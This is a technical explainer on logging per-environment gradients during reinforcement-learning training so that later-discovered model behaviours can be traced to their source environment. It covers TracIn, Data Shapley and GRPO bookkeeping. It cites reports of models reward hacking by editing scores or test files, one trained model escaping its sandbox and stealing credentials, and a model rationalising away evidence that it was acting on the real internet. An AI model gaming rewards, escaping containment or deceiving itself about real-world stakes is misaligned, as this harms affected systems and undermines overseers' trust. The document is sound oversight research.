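# Logging Gradients During Training to Trace Later-Discovered Behavior to Training Environments

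## What problem does logging gradients during training try to solve?

Gradient logging is a proposed way to find which part of a language model's training taught it a particular behavior. Developers now train language models on large mixtures of automatically scored tasks, and an unwanted behavior may become apparent only after training ends, when nothing in the finished model identifies the tasks responsible. A developer who logs gradients stores a compressed record, at every training step, of how each source of tasks changed the model, and can check those records once the behavior is known.

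### From prompt to parameter update

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities, and training changes the parameters. In supervised training, the developer supplies text for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, a program or a second model scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

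The tasks come from environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment as the set of actions open to the model plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds a prompt and a grader. They acknowledge that usage varies, and a slightly larger unit is convenient for gradient logging. Here, an environment means a source of tasks together with the code or model that scores attempts at them. A developer can add such a unit to the training mixture or remove it. For example, a copy of a spreadsheet program with a few hundred exercises and their answer checks would be one environment.

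A training step starts with a batch of prompts from various environments. The model attempts each prompt several times. Each attempt, including all the text and actions the model produced, is called a rollout, and a grader gives it a reward. The model learns from the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than expected. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the expected score is the average reward for all rollouts on the same prompt. If one of four attempts passes the tests and gets 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Many versions then divide these advantages by the spread of rewards within the group. If all four attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal.

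The trainer then uses gradients to turn advantages into parameter changes. If a model had just two parameters, it could be shown as a point on a map, with one parameter giving the distance east and the other the distance north. The height of the ground could represent a quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the logarithm of the probability of one rollout. The gradient at a point is the arrow that points straight uphill, and its length gives the steepness. A real model has billions of parameters, but the arithmetic is the same. The trainer computes this arrow for each rollout and multiplies it by the rollout's advantage, so that the update tends to make good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely. It adds up the resulting arrows from the whole batch, and a procedure called the optimizer converts the sum into a small parameter update. The part of the update due to one environment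 is that environment's contribution vector.

### Faults that surface late

This procedure doesn't distinguish a solution from a trick. If the grader accepts the trick, the advantage is positive and the trick becomes more likely. Practitioners call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models in all four reinforcement-learning scenarios learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, for instance by altering a score field directly, although nobody had told them to cheat.

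Developers do screen environments for faults. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a check in which several agents attempt a coding task and a separate agent inspects their attempts for errors and exploitable weaknesses. But screening catches only the faults that the inspector recognizes beforehand. Laboratories also buy environments from outside suppliers, so a hostile supplier could in principle plant a reward for some rare behavior, and the update step would process it like any other reward.

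The behavior may also appear in settings very different from those where the model learned it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one of Anthropic's large Claude models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never did this. However, the trained model appeared well behaved in evaluations without a clear grader, and the researchers judged the problem very hard to detect with ordinary behavioral tests. A developer who relied on such tests could release the model and discover the problem months later.

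Some faults are in the scoring system rather than in the tasks. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models before anyone noticed it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company searched for the reason its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and staff and users noticed an even bigger rise a few months later with GPT-5.4. An internal analysis then found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Next, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning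 outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Finally, OpenAI plotted mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

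The investigation was well done, and its conclusion is quite persuasive. It also had advantages that other investigations will lack, since the symptom was a searchable word and a product setting pointed to the likely cause. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, so the evidence for the cause remains indirect. The answer also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the source and showed the habit again.

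### Retraining without the suspect

Researchers can test a suspected environment directly by training the model again without it, keeping everything else the same, and measuring the behavior in both models. This leave-out retraining is the reference for checking any method that needs less compute.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, carried out a small version with GRPO on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. He planted a behavior by giving a bonus to rollouts that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", which the model was to associate with the prompt word "frobnitz". Without the boosted rollouts, the share of test prompts that elicited the word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions. Removing an equal number of other rollouts made no difference in any of them. In the first repetition the model still produced the word on about 65% of the test prompts after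 the removal, because a short round of supervised training had already taught it the association. The test therefore measures how much of a behavior depends on the removed material, and the answer need not be all or nothing. (Nautiyal removed individual rollouts; removing an environment would take out every rollout it supplied.)

Retraining a production model without each environment in turn is difficult because there can be so many environments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an Nvidia model, reports one training stage with 21. *RLVE* (2025) used collections of up to 256, and *Agent World Model* (2026) scaled training to 526 synthetic environments. Each run can also take a lot of computing time. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes infrastructure built to sustain training for several weeks on 512 Nvidia H200 processors. If one run took two weeks on such a cluster, leaving out each of 256 environments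 in turn would occupy it for almost ten years. One run per environment may not be enough, because results can vary between runs. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their random seed ended with the planted behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

An investigator could reduce the amount of retraining by leaving out half the environments at once, checking whether the behavior survives, and continuing to halve the set of candidates. This would identify a single responsible environment among 256 in eight rounds. But a model trained on half the mixture differs in many other ways, and the method can mislead if two environments teach the same thing. Retraining a smaller model also takes less compute. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reran a scaled-down version of the later training stages on a small Claude model to look for the origin of a form of misbehavior.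 In each case, though, it is an open question whether a small model acquires the behavior in the same way as a large one. Investigators can also restart from a checkpoint partway through the run, but the model at that point already retains whatever the suspected environment taught it earlier.

### A record made in advance

The proposal is to do part of the work during the original run. At each step, the trainer separates the update into each environment's contribution, compresses each contribution into a short vector, and stores it in a gradient log with the step number and environment name. When someone later notices a behavior, investigators choose a number that measures it, such as the log-probability of a typical bad response, and compute the gradient of that number, called the query gradient. They compress it in the same way and compare it with the stored vectors. Environments whose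 contributions repeatedly pointed in the direction of the query gradient become the main candidates, and the laboratory can limit retraining to those few.

The comparison uses the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two arrows and adds the results. On the two-parameter map, suppose the measure of bad behavior has gradient (2, 1), so it rises most steeply toward the east and a little north. In one step, a coding environment moves the parameters by (0.3, 0.1), a mathematics environment by (−0.1, 0.2) and a chat environment by (−0.2, 0.1). The dot product for coding is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, so that step moved the model uphill, toward the behavior. For mathematics it is 0, so that step ran along a contour line and left the measure unchanged. For chat it is −0.3, a small move downhill. For short steps, these numbers approximate the actual change in the measure. Adding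 up each environment's numbers over the run gives its influence score.

Logging gradients during training predates today's mixtures of environments. In an early experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and stored the parameter changes from each of about 292,000 training examples, which took up about 882 gigabytes. They had first stored one change per batch, but found no relation between the change and the batch's text. Storing changes by example revealed some relations. For instance, one neuron's weights shifted sharply on text containing the word "war". Among sampled cases in which the model predicted "war" with that neuron either on or off, switching it off changed the prediction 56% of the time. In all, the experiment linked only 23 neurons to particular words, mostly in the last layer. The researchers estimated that a full record for a model the size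 of GPT-3 would need 490 exabytes, or 490 billion gigabytes, which explains the interest in compression. The experiment used only supervised training with the simplest kind of optimizer, so it is weak evidence of how well a log would work in reinforcement learning. Nautiyal's tests of gradient methods under GRPO give reason to doubt that it would work well there.

### Display, push and removal

Investigators can use a gradient log to find out which environment pushed the model's parameters toward a behavior in the actual training run. Even with a perfect log, they would need transcripts to see in which environment the model displayed the behavior during training, and they would have to retrain the model without an environment to learn whether the behavior would then be absent.

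The environment where a behavior appears most often may not be one that reinforced it, and removing an environment that did reinforce it may not prevent it. Suppose a model in a coding environment often edits the tests instead of fixing the program. If the grader gives those rollouts a low reward, their advantages are negative, and training there discourages test-editing even if that environment's transcripts contain the most of it. If two environments both reward test-editing, each pushes the parameters toward it, yet leaving out either one may change little because the other still teaches it. In principle, a behavior can also depend on an environment that never rewards it. Without an environment that taught it to navigate a file system, for example, the model might never have come across the test files. There is some evidence that environments depend on each other in practice. *Nemotron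 3 Super* found that training on all environments together gave stable gains, while training on a single one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

A 2026 investigation by Anthropic touched on all three questions. During cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic wanted to know where this "biased reasoning" came from. To check whether the model displayed it during training, Anthropic used classifiers to read training transcripts. They flagged milder forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. A rarer pattern, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated, appeared in about 0.025% of episodes. These were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of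 which had no working solution.

Anthropic argued that its environments did not seem to reward the behavior directly, because the rates did not rise over training. This argument is reasonable but weak, because a flat or falling total is also compatible with one environment pushing the behavior up while others push it down. A separate record for each environment could in principle distinguish these situations. Anthropic itself thought it unclear how closely the mild forms in training were related to the severe one in the incident.

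For the third question, Anthropic ran something close to a retraining test, except that it added environments instead of leaving some out. It started from a checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning and trained a version with more environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. Anthropic found no single root cause but concluded that leaving early versions of such environments out of Mythos 5's training had been a mistake.

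A gradient log could not have pointed to that omission, because an environment outside the training mixture leaves no contribution vectors. Anthropic described another such omission in a May 2026 post. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its environments for teaching harmlessness were plain chats without tools. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to these environments substantially reduced misbehavior when the model acted as an agent, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

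## How can stored gradients show which environment raised a behavior?

A training step changes the parameters only slightly, so its effect on a smooth measure of behavior is approximately a sum of one term per environment. An investigator can add up these terms over a whole run if the trainer saved the necessary data.

### The effect of one step

Let f be the number that measures the behavior, and let q be the query gradient at the current parameters. A training step adds an update u to the parameters. If the ground around the current point were a perfectly even slope, the change in f would be exactly the dot product of q and u. Real slopes bend, so this is an approximation, known as first-order:

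change in f ≈ q · u

The error shrinks faster than the step does: halving the step cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Now suppose that two environments supplied the update, so that u = a + b, where a and b are their contribution vectors. Then

q · u = q · a + q · b

The first term on the right is environment A's effect on the behavior in that step, and the second is B's. A's influence score for the run is the sum of its effects over all steps:

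score of A = q₁ · a₁ + q₂ · a₂ + q₃ · a₃ + …

Here a₁ is A's contribution vector at step 1 and q₁ is the query gradient just before that step. The query gradient has to be computed afresh for each step because the slope at one point on the map differs from the slope at another. (The split into a and b is exact when the optimizer simply adds up gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales them.)

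The scores of all the environments should add up to the total change in f over the run. Investigators can check this with little compute by measuring f on the first and last checkpoints and comparing the difference with the sum of the scores. A large gap would mean that the steps were too big for the approximation, that the query gradients came from the wrong points, or that something other than the environments moved the parameters. A small gap is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since errors of opposite sign can cancel.

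### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this sum for supervised training under the name TracIn. Its derivation starts with a model that trains on one example at a time. At each step, a researcher can record how much the loss on a test example falls and credit the fall to the training example used. (Loss is a measure of error, usually the negative log-probability of a given text for a language model.) These credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss between the start and end of training.

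In practice, trainers process examples in batches, so the exact fall in the test example's loss comes from the whole batch, with no obvious way to divide it among the examples. The first-order approximation can be divided, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, and its dot product with the test example's gradient is therefore the average of their individual dot products. Each time the trainer uses an example, TracIn takes the dot product of that example's loss gradient with the test example's, multiplies it by the learning rate (which sets the step size), and divides by the batch size. The training example's score is the sum of these amounts.

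Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted change in loss at each step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. That is reassuring for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the predictions were the right size, because doubling them all would give the same correlation.

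TracIn attributes the total change in loss over the actual training run to individual examples, so it credits both of two near-identical examples even when removing either one alone and retraining would make no difference. Garima and colleagues consider the leave-one-out result inferior in this case, which seems right when the goal is to find where a behavior came from.

### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same sum from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint profit among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the players could have joined.

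Wang and colleagues apply this to training by treating each step as a game whose players are the training examples in that step's batch. For any subset of these examples, they consider the update that the subset alone would have caused, starting from the model's actual parameters at that step. The subset's profit, or utility, is the loss on a chosen validation example after this update minus the loss before it. An example's value for the run is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

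Suppose that in one step environment A alone would raise the measure of a behavior by 3 units, B alone would raise it by 1, and both together raise it by 6. A adds 3 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. B adds 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values add up to 6, the full effect of the step. Shapley values always add up to the total, and the Shapley value is the only rule that combines this property with three others: an environment that changes nothing gets nothing, interchangeable environments get equal shares, and an environment's share of the sum of two effects is the sum of its shares of each. Because of the last property, the researchers can add up values across steps, and an investigator can build a query from several bad responses and add their scores.

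Calculated directly, the Shapley value would be hopelessly expensive. A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and a run has many thousands of batches. But under the first-order approximation, players don't interact. Each one adds the same amount whatever order they join in, so its Shapley value is just its own dot product. Wang and colleagues prove that the value of a training example in one step is

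−(learning rate) × (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the training loss)

This is the TracIn score with the opposite sign. They call it "TracIN-Ideal", which could confuse readers because Garima and colleagues had used almost the same name for the exact fall in loss.

The utility has a minus sign because it is a change in loss. A negative value means that the example lowered the loss, which most people would call helpful, although elsewhere the same paper uses positive values for helpful data. Here, a positive influence score always means that the environment increased the behavior, since that is the simplest convention for tracing. If f is the log-probability of a bad response, the loss on that response is −f, so lowering the loss increases the behavior, and the score has the same sign as in TracIn.

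Both papers score individual examples, but adding the scores of an environment's examples gives the environment's first-order score, because its contribution vector is the sum of their contributions.

### Interactions within a step

In the example with 3, 1 and 6 units, the environments achieved 2 units more together than separately. A first-order score misses this. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a second-order version, which takes into account how the slope itself changes. In the notation used above, A's effect in one step becomes

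q · a + ½ a · (H u)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how q changes as the parameters move, and u is the whole update. The extra term gives A half of its interaction with every other participant, plus the effect of the slope changing under its own push. If a behavior gets harder to increase as it becomes more common, two environments that push in the same direction achieve less together than their separate effects would suggest, and the correction lowers both scores.

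Wang and colleagues measured the error in these approximations during supervised training of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of text. They drew 20 random subsets from a batch and compared the predicted change in validation loss with the real change for each. The first-order error was generally under 5% at a learning rate of 0.001 and under 10% at 0.0001. The second-order errors were under 2% and under 4%, respectively. The researchers attribute the larger errors at the smaller learning rate to rounding, because rounding errors make up a larger fraction of the change in loss when that change is very small.

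These figures suggest that the first-order score is accurate enough for a single step. But they exclude the 20% most extreme cases, to avoid dividing by changes close to zero, and they cover only updates from plain gradients, without reinforcement learning. Each hypothetical update also starts from the model's real parameters, so the errors don't show how a model would have developed if an example had been missing from the start.

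The GPT-2 study also comes close to scoring environments, because the Pile's text comes from 16 named domains. For a validation text about mathematics, the researchers added up the second-order values of all texts from each domain. ArXiv papers accounted for a far larger share of the value than of the data. General web pages had a positive effect in the first few iterations, then a negative one, and eventually almost none. A single total for the run would have hidden that reversal, which is a good reason to record the step number with every entry in a gradient log.

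### Scores without separate gradients

Training software normally computes one gradient for a whole batch rather than one for each example, because graphics processors are much faster that way. Getting separate gradients would require either a backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for every example or enough memory to hold all the gradients at once. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) gives the memory needed as the batch size times the number of parameters. In the GPT-2 experiment, with 16 examples per batch, this is about 2 billion numbers.

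Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the ghost dot-product. Most of a language model's parameters are in layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights to produce a list of outputs. For a single input list, each entry in the matrix's gradient is one of the input numbers multiplied by one of the output derivatives, which measure how the loss changes with each output. The gradient is therefore a multiplication table of two short lists, and the dot product of two such gradients is the dot product of their input lists times the dot product of their lists of output derivatives.

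In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, an example with inputs (1, 2) and output derivatives (3, 1) has a gradient with entries 3, 1, 6 and 2. A second example, with inputs (2, 0) and output derivatives (1, 1), has a gradient with entries 2, 2, 0 and 0. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 0 + 0 = 8. The shortcut multiplies the dot product of the inputs, 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, by the dot product of the output derivatives, 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, which also gives 8. It saves no work in a layer this small, but with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it takes about 8,000 multiplications, while the direct method takes almost 17 million.

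The backward pass already produces both lists, so the researchers add the validation example to the batch, run one backward pass, compute the scores, and leave the validation example out of the parameter update. On a single Nvidia A100 processor, training with first-order scores took barely longer than ordinary training, while second-order scores roughly doubled the time. Both versions were more than 30 times faster than the direct method.

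The shortcut is harder to apply to text, because each token contributes its own multiplication table, and every token of one text has to be compared with every token of the other. Wang and colleagues calculate that the shortcut saves memory only if twice the square of the text's length in tokens is less than the number of weights in the matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. A long rollout in a coding environment could well exceed that, and forming the gradients would then use less memory.

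### Keeping vectors instead of scores

The ghost dot-product has a much more serious drawback for a behavior that someone discovers later. The validation example must be in the batch during training, and only a single score for each training example remains afterward. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the validation data in advance. A laboratory could list behaviors it already worries about and compute scores for them as it trains. This would take little extra compute and would probably be worthwhile, but the list would be unlikely to include something as unexpected as goblins.

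The alternative is to store the contribution vector itself. An investigator can later take its dot product with any query gradient, including one nobody thought of during training.

Suppose a model has two parameters and trains for two steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Environment A pushes the parameters by (2, 0) in the first step and (1, 1) in the second. Environment B pushes them by (0, 1) and then (−1, 2). The log stores these pushes multiplied by the learning rate, as contribution vectors. Months later, someone notices a behavior whose query gradient was (0.5, 1) before the first step and (0, 1) before the second. Someone later asks about a second behavior, whose query gradient was (1, 0) before both steps.

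| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution vector of A | (0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | |
| Contribution vector of B | (0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2) | |
| **First behavior:** query gradient | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | |
| Effect of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Effect of B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Second behavior:** query gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | |
| Effect of A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Effect of B | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

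Both environments raised the first behavior, B somewhat more than A. A caused the increase in the second behavior, which B partly offset. If the trainer had kept only the scores for the first behavior, nobody could have worked out which environment raised the second.

The second step also shows why the log has to separate the environments. A's push of 0.1 along the first parameter canceled B's push of −0.1, so the whole update in that step was (0, 0.3), and a record of whole updates would show no effect on the second behavior.

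Garima and colleagues had already described such a record in an appendix. At every step, the trainer shortens the gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, scales it by the learning rate and saves it. The gradient of any later test example is multiplied by the same matrix, and the saved vectors can be reused for any number of queries. *Traceprop* (2026) applies this idea by capturing each example's gradient during training, whereas most attribution methods compute the gradients in a separate pass over the data after training. It rebuilds each gradient from a layer's inputs and output derivatives, which the training loop already has and normally discards, and stores it in compressed form with the name of the source file. An environment's name could replace the file name.

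### A query gradient for every step

For the first behavior, the table uses a different query gradient at each step, which a log alone can't provide. If the investigator had only the model from before the second step, the query gradient would be (0, 1) at every step. A's score would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, while B's would stay at 0.3. To get the right answer, the investigator needs a checkpoint saved before each step.

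Saving a checkpoint at every training step is rarely practical. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 5,000 checkpoints would fill a petabyte. To avoid this problem, Garima and colleagues proposed a version of TracIn that uses a small number of checkpoints. At each one, it computes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, as though the model had trained on the training example at that point. It then adds up the dot products. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the calculation less accurate.

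In Garima and colleagues' experiments, the choice of checkpoint affected the results. They trained an image classifier on data with some wrong labels and looked at which mislabeled images scored highest for influence on their own loss. The top-scoring images included relatively many deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one, probably because the model learned to recognize different things at different times. On their digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full step-by-step sum than the final checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. Late in training, the gradients are tiny and carry little information.

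A gradient log needs less guesswork than this because each contribution vector comes from the exact parameters and data of its own step, and only the query gradient has to come from a nearby checkpoint. This should matter even more in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its rollouts during training and would not generate them in the same way later. But the advice to save checkpoints while the loss is falling quickly is hard to follow when nobody knows which behavior to watch.

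Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, do without the intermediate query gradients. Their method, data value embedding, stores a vector for each training example that already includes an estimate of how later training altered the example's effect, so a query needs only the gradient of the final model. They developed and tested it on supervised training, with plain gradient steps in mind. It estimates how the final model would change if the example had been missing from one step, which is different from the sum in the table.

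### The same sum in reinforcement learning

The derivation needs only an update that can be divided into parts, not labels or correct answers, so it also applies to reinforcement learning. Researchers have begun to use TracIn scores there. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses them to score training examples by their effect on a validation set while training language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

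Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, used influence scores to track how a behavior formed. They trained an agent with PPO in a simple driving simulation and took as f the log-probability that it would slow down when close behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the top records came from situations similar to the one being studied. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and mainly noise. This pattern is consistent with the scores tracking how the agent learned, but the simulation was small, and the researchers did not confirm the result by retraining the agent without those records.

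Nautiyal's experiment with the planted nonsense word gives a less encouraging result. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions, so an environment that produces large updates can score highly for many different behaviors. When Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size alone, without a query, the ranking found the steps with planted rollouts at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance. In two of three repetitions, it matched or beat the best method that used a query. This is partly because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards. The bonus for the nonsense word created such groups, so the steps with planted rollouts tended to have larger gradients.

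An investigator with a gradient log should therefore compare any ranking of environments with a ranking by length alone. Length cannot show whether an environment raised or lowered a behavior. In the worked example, B raised one behavior and lowered the other with the same two vectors. Nautiyal's step-level test stored one vector per step, so all the rollouts in a step had identical scores. Storing a separate vector for each environment would let scores differ between environments, but rollouts from the same environment in a step would still share a score.

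In reinforcement learning, the sum also leaves out an indirect influence. Hu and colleagues point out that a training record changes the model, which then produces different data to learn from. Suppose practice in a file-system environment helps the model find editable test files in a coding environment. The coding environment's contribution vectors will contain nearly all of the push toward test-editing, and the file-system environment will get almost no credit for the discovery in the influence scores. Hu and colleagues warn that such errors may compound exponentially from one round of data collection to the next, so they calculate scores only within a single round, where the data are fixed.

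## What counts as one environment's contribution in a reinforcement-learning update?

The worked examples above took the contribution vectors as given. In a real run, the trainer has to calculate them from hundreds or thousands of rollouts, and some numbers in that calculation depend on every environment in the batch.

### The sum over an environment's rollouts

Suppose a GRPO batch contains N rollouts. Rollout i has advantage Aᵢ and a length of Tᵢ tokens, counting only the text that the model wrote. Let gᵢ be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the sum of the gradients for its individual tokens. If the trainer makes one update per batch, the gradient it follows is

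G = (A₁g₁/T₁ + A₂g₂/T₂ + …) / N

Each rollout answers one prompt, and each prompt comes from one environment, so sorting the terms by environment splits G exactly. The share of environment E is

G_E = (sum of Aᵢgᵢ/Tᵢ over E's rollouts) / N

With plain gradient steps, E's contribution vector is G_E times the learning rate. N has to remain the size of the whole batch, because dividing by the number of E's own rollouts would give E's average gradient per rollout, and the environments' shares would no longer add up to G.

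The advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so the group's summed gradient depends on how its rollouts differ. If every attempt at a task contains the same verbal habit, the gradient terms that strengthen and weaken it largely cancel. A habit that appears only in the higher-scoring attempts is reinforced, whether or not it affected the score.

### Numbers that change the share

Nautiyal notes that dividing advantages by the spread of rewards in their group gives every group with unequal rewards an update of comparable scale. The gradients themselves still vary in size. If one of four rollouts succeeds, the division raises its advantage from 0.75 to about 1.73. But if a grader gives two rollouts 0.51 and 0.49, their advantages become 1 and −1, the same as if one had passed and the other had failed. A grader that scores an irrelevant habit slightly higher can therefore reinforce it strongly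 when the rollouts would otherwise score the same. The log should keep the final advantages together with each group's mean reward and spread, so that an investigator can see the original gap. If the trainer divides by the spread of the whole batch instead, one environment's rewards change the size of another's advantages, and the log needs the batch-wide spread.

A group whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes no gradient in an implementation like Nautiyal's, where the loss has no other term. Its rollouts may still count toward N. If the trainer discards them, N falls and every other rollout weighs more, so the log should record the N that the trainer used. It should also record the number of equal-reward groups in each environment, because a zero vector could otherwise mean that the environment was absent from the batch, that the model solved all its tasks, or that the model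 failed them all.

Trainers also differ in how they average over tokens. The formula above divides each rollout's gradient by that rollout's length. A trainer can instead sum the gradients of all tokens in the batch and divide by the total number of tokens. If a batch has one coding rollout of 9,000 tokens and one mathematics rollout of 1,000, averaging within rollouts gives each half the weight, while averaging over the batch gives the coding rollout 90%. The split between environments is exact either way, but with batch-wide averaging, the length of the coding rollout affects how much the mathematics rollout counts. The log therefore needs the batch's total token count as well as the length of each rollout. Because such conventions are easy to get wrong, Nautiyal used the same function to compute the loss in training and in his later analysis of individual rollouts.

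A further correction is needed when the trainer makes several updates on one batch, because after the first update the model is no longer exactly the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO and GRPO therefore multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. They also apply clipping, which ignores a token once its ratio has passed a limit in the direction that the advantage favors. With a limit of 20%, which Hu and colleagues used in their PPO experiments, a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. It contributes nothing to the current update if its advantage is positive, but still contributes, with a weight of 1.3, if its advantage is negative. An investigator can reconstruct these weights only if the log contains each token's original log-probability.

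Reusing a rollout for several updates also produces several different gradients. In each round of most of their small-scale experiments, Hu and colleagues collected 2,048 records, divided them into batches of 64 and went through the whole set ten times, for a total of 320 updates. An environment's contribution to a round is the sum of its contributions to all the updates. Multiplying its first gradient by the number of passes would be inaccurate, because the model, the ratios and the set of ignored tokens change between updates. Each log entry therefore needs to include both the round number and the number of the update within that round.

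Many trainers penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* subtracts this penalty from the reward, so the penalty enters through the advantages. In that case, the log should keep the reward before and after the deduction. Other implementations add the penalty to the loss, so every rollout adds a second gradient that pulls the model back toward the reference, even in a group with equal rewards. This gradient depends on the environment's prompts but not on its grader. If the contribution vector includes it, an environment can seem to discourage a behavior only because the reference model rarely showed that behavior. It is better to store this gradient as a separate vector, along with the penalty's weight.

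Finally, trainers usually limit the length of the whole gradient to keep one unusual batch from disrupting training. Suppose the limit is 1, mathematics contributes (3, 0) and coding contributes (0, 4). The total has length 5, so the trainer multiplies everything by 0.2, which reduces the mathematics contribution to (0.6, 0). Without coding, the trainer would have reduced it only to (1, 0). Coding therefore made the mathematics contribution smaller, even though the two point in unrelated directions. The log needs to include the scaling factor for each update. The trainer can compute this factor only after adding up the full gradient, so a vector stored while it goes through the environments can include the advantages and token weights but not this factor.

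### Steps, environments, rollouts and tokens

A trainer can use the same formula to keep records at different levels of detail. For a step with 1,000 rollouts of 5,000 tokens each, drawn from 20 environments, the trainer could store one vector for the whole step, one per environment (20), one per rollout (1,000) or one per token (5 million). Storage grows in proportion to the number of vectors.

Logging a separate vector for each environment at each step lets a developer tell apart the environments in a mixed batch, which a single vector per step can't do. It also fits the decision the developer is likely to face, which is whether to remove or repair an environment.

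However, an environment's sum can hide contributions that cancel out. Suppose two rollouts from a coding environment contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (0, 0), so the environment gets a score of zero for that step, no matter which behavior a developer later investigates. Zero is the correct net effect on the parameters, but one task's grader may have rewarded the model for editing tests while another's penalized it, and the developer would want to find and repair the faulty task. The problem grows with the size and variety of the environment.

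The trainer could partly fix this by storing two sums per environment, one for rollouts with positive advantages and one for those with negative advantages. This would separate the rewarded test-editing from the penalized test-editing. It would not help if two successful rollouts pushed in opposite directions, as when one task rewarded blunt answers and another rewarded tactful ones. The trainer could also add up the lengths of the individual rollouts' contributions. In the example, those lengths add up to 2 while the summed vector has length 0, so an investigator would at least know that some contributions had canceled.

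A vector for each rollout removes this ambiguity and lets the investigator trace a contribution to a transcript. It is most useful if the trainer stores the compressed gᵢ and the advantage separately. The compression is linear, so multiplying the two gives the same result as compressing their product, as Nautiyal does in his analysis of individual rollouts. Separate storage lets an investigator who finds a faulty grader substitute corrected advantages and estimate what the same rollouts would have contributed. An environment's sum doesn't allow this because it combines rollouts with different advantages.

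Even one rollout can mix text that shows a behavior with text that doesn't. If a 5,000-token solution includes a single line that disables a test, the other lines may account for most of the rollout's gradient. In Nautiyal's planted-word experiment, the direction of the behavior was clearer in the gradients of the relevant tokens than in whole-rollout gradients. However, the planted word was a single token, whereas a behavior such as flattery could be spread over an entire answer.

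### Scores within a PPO round

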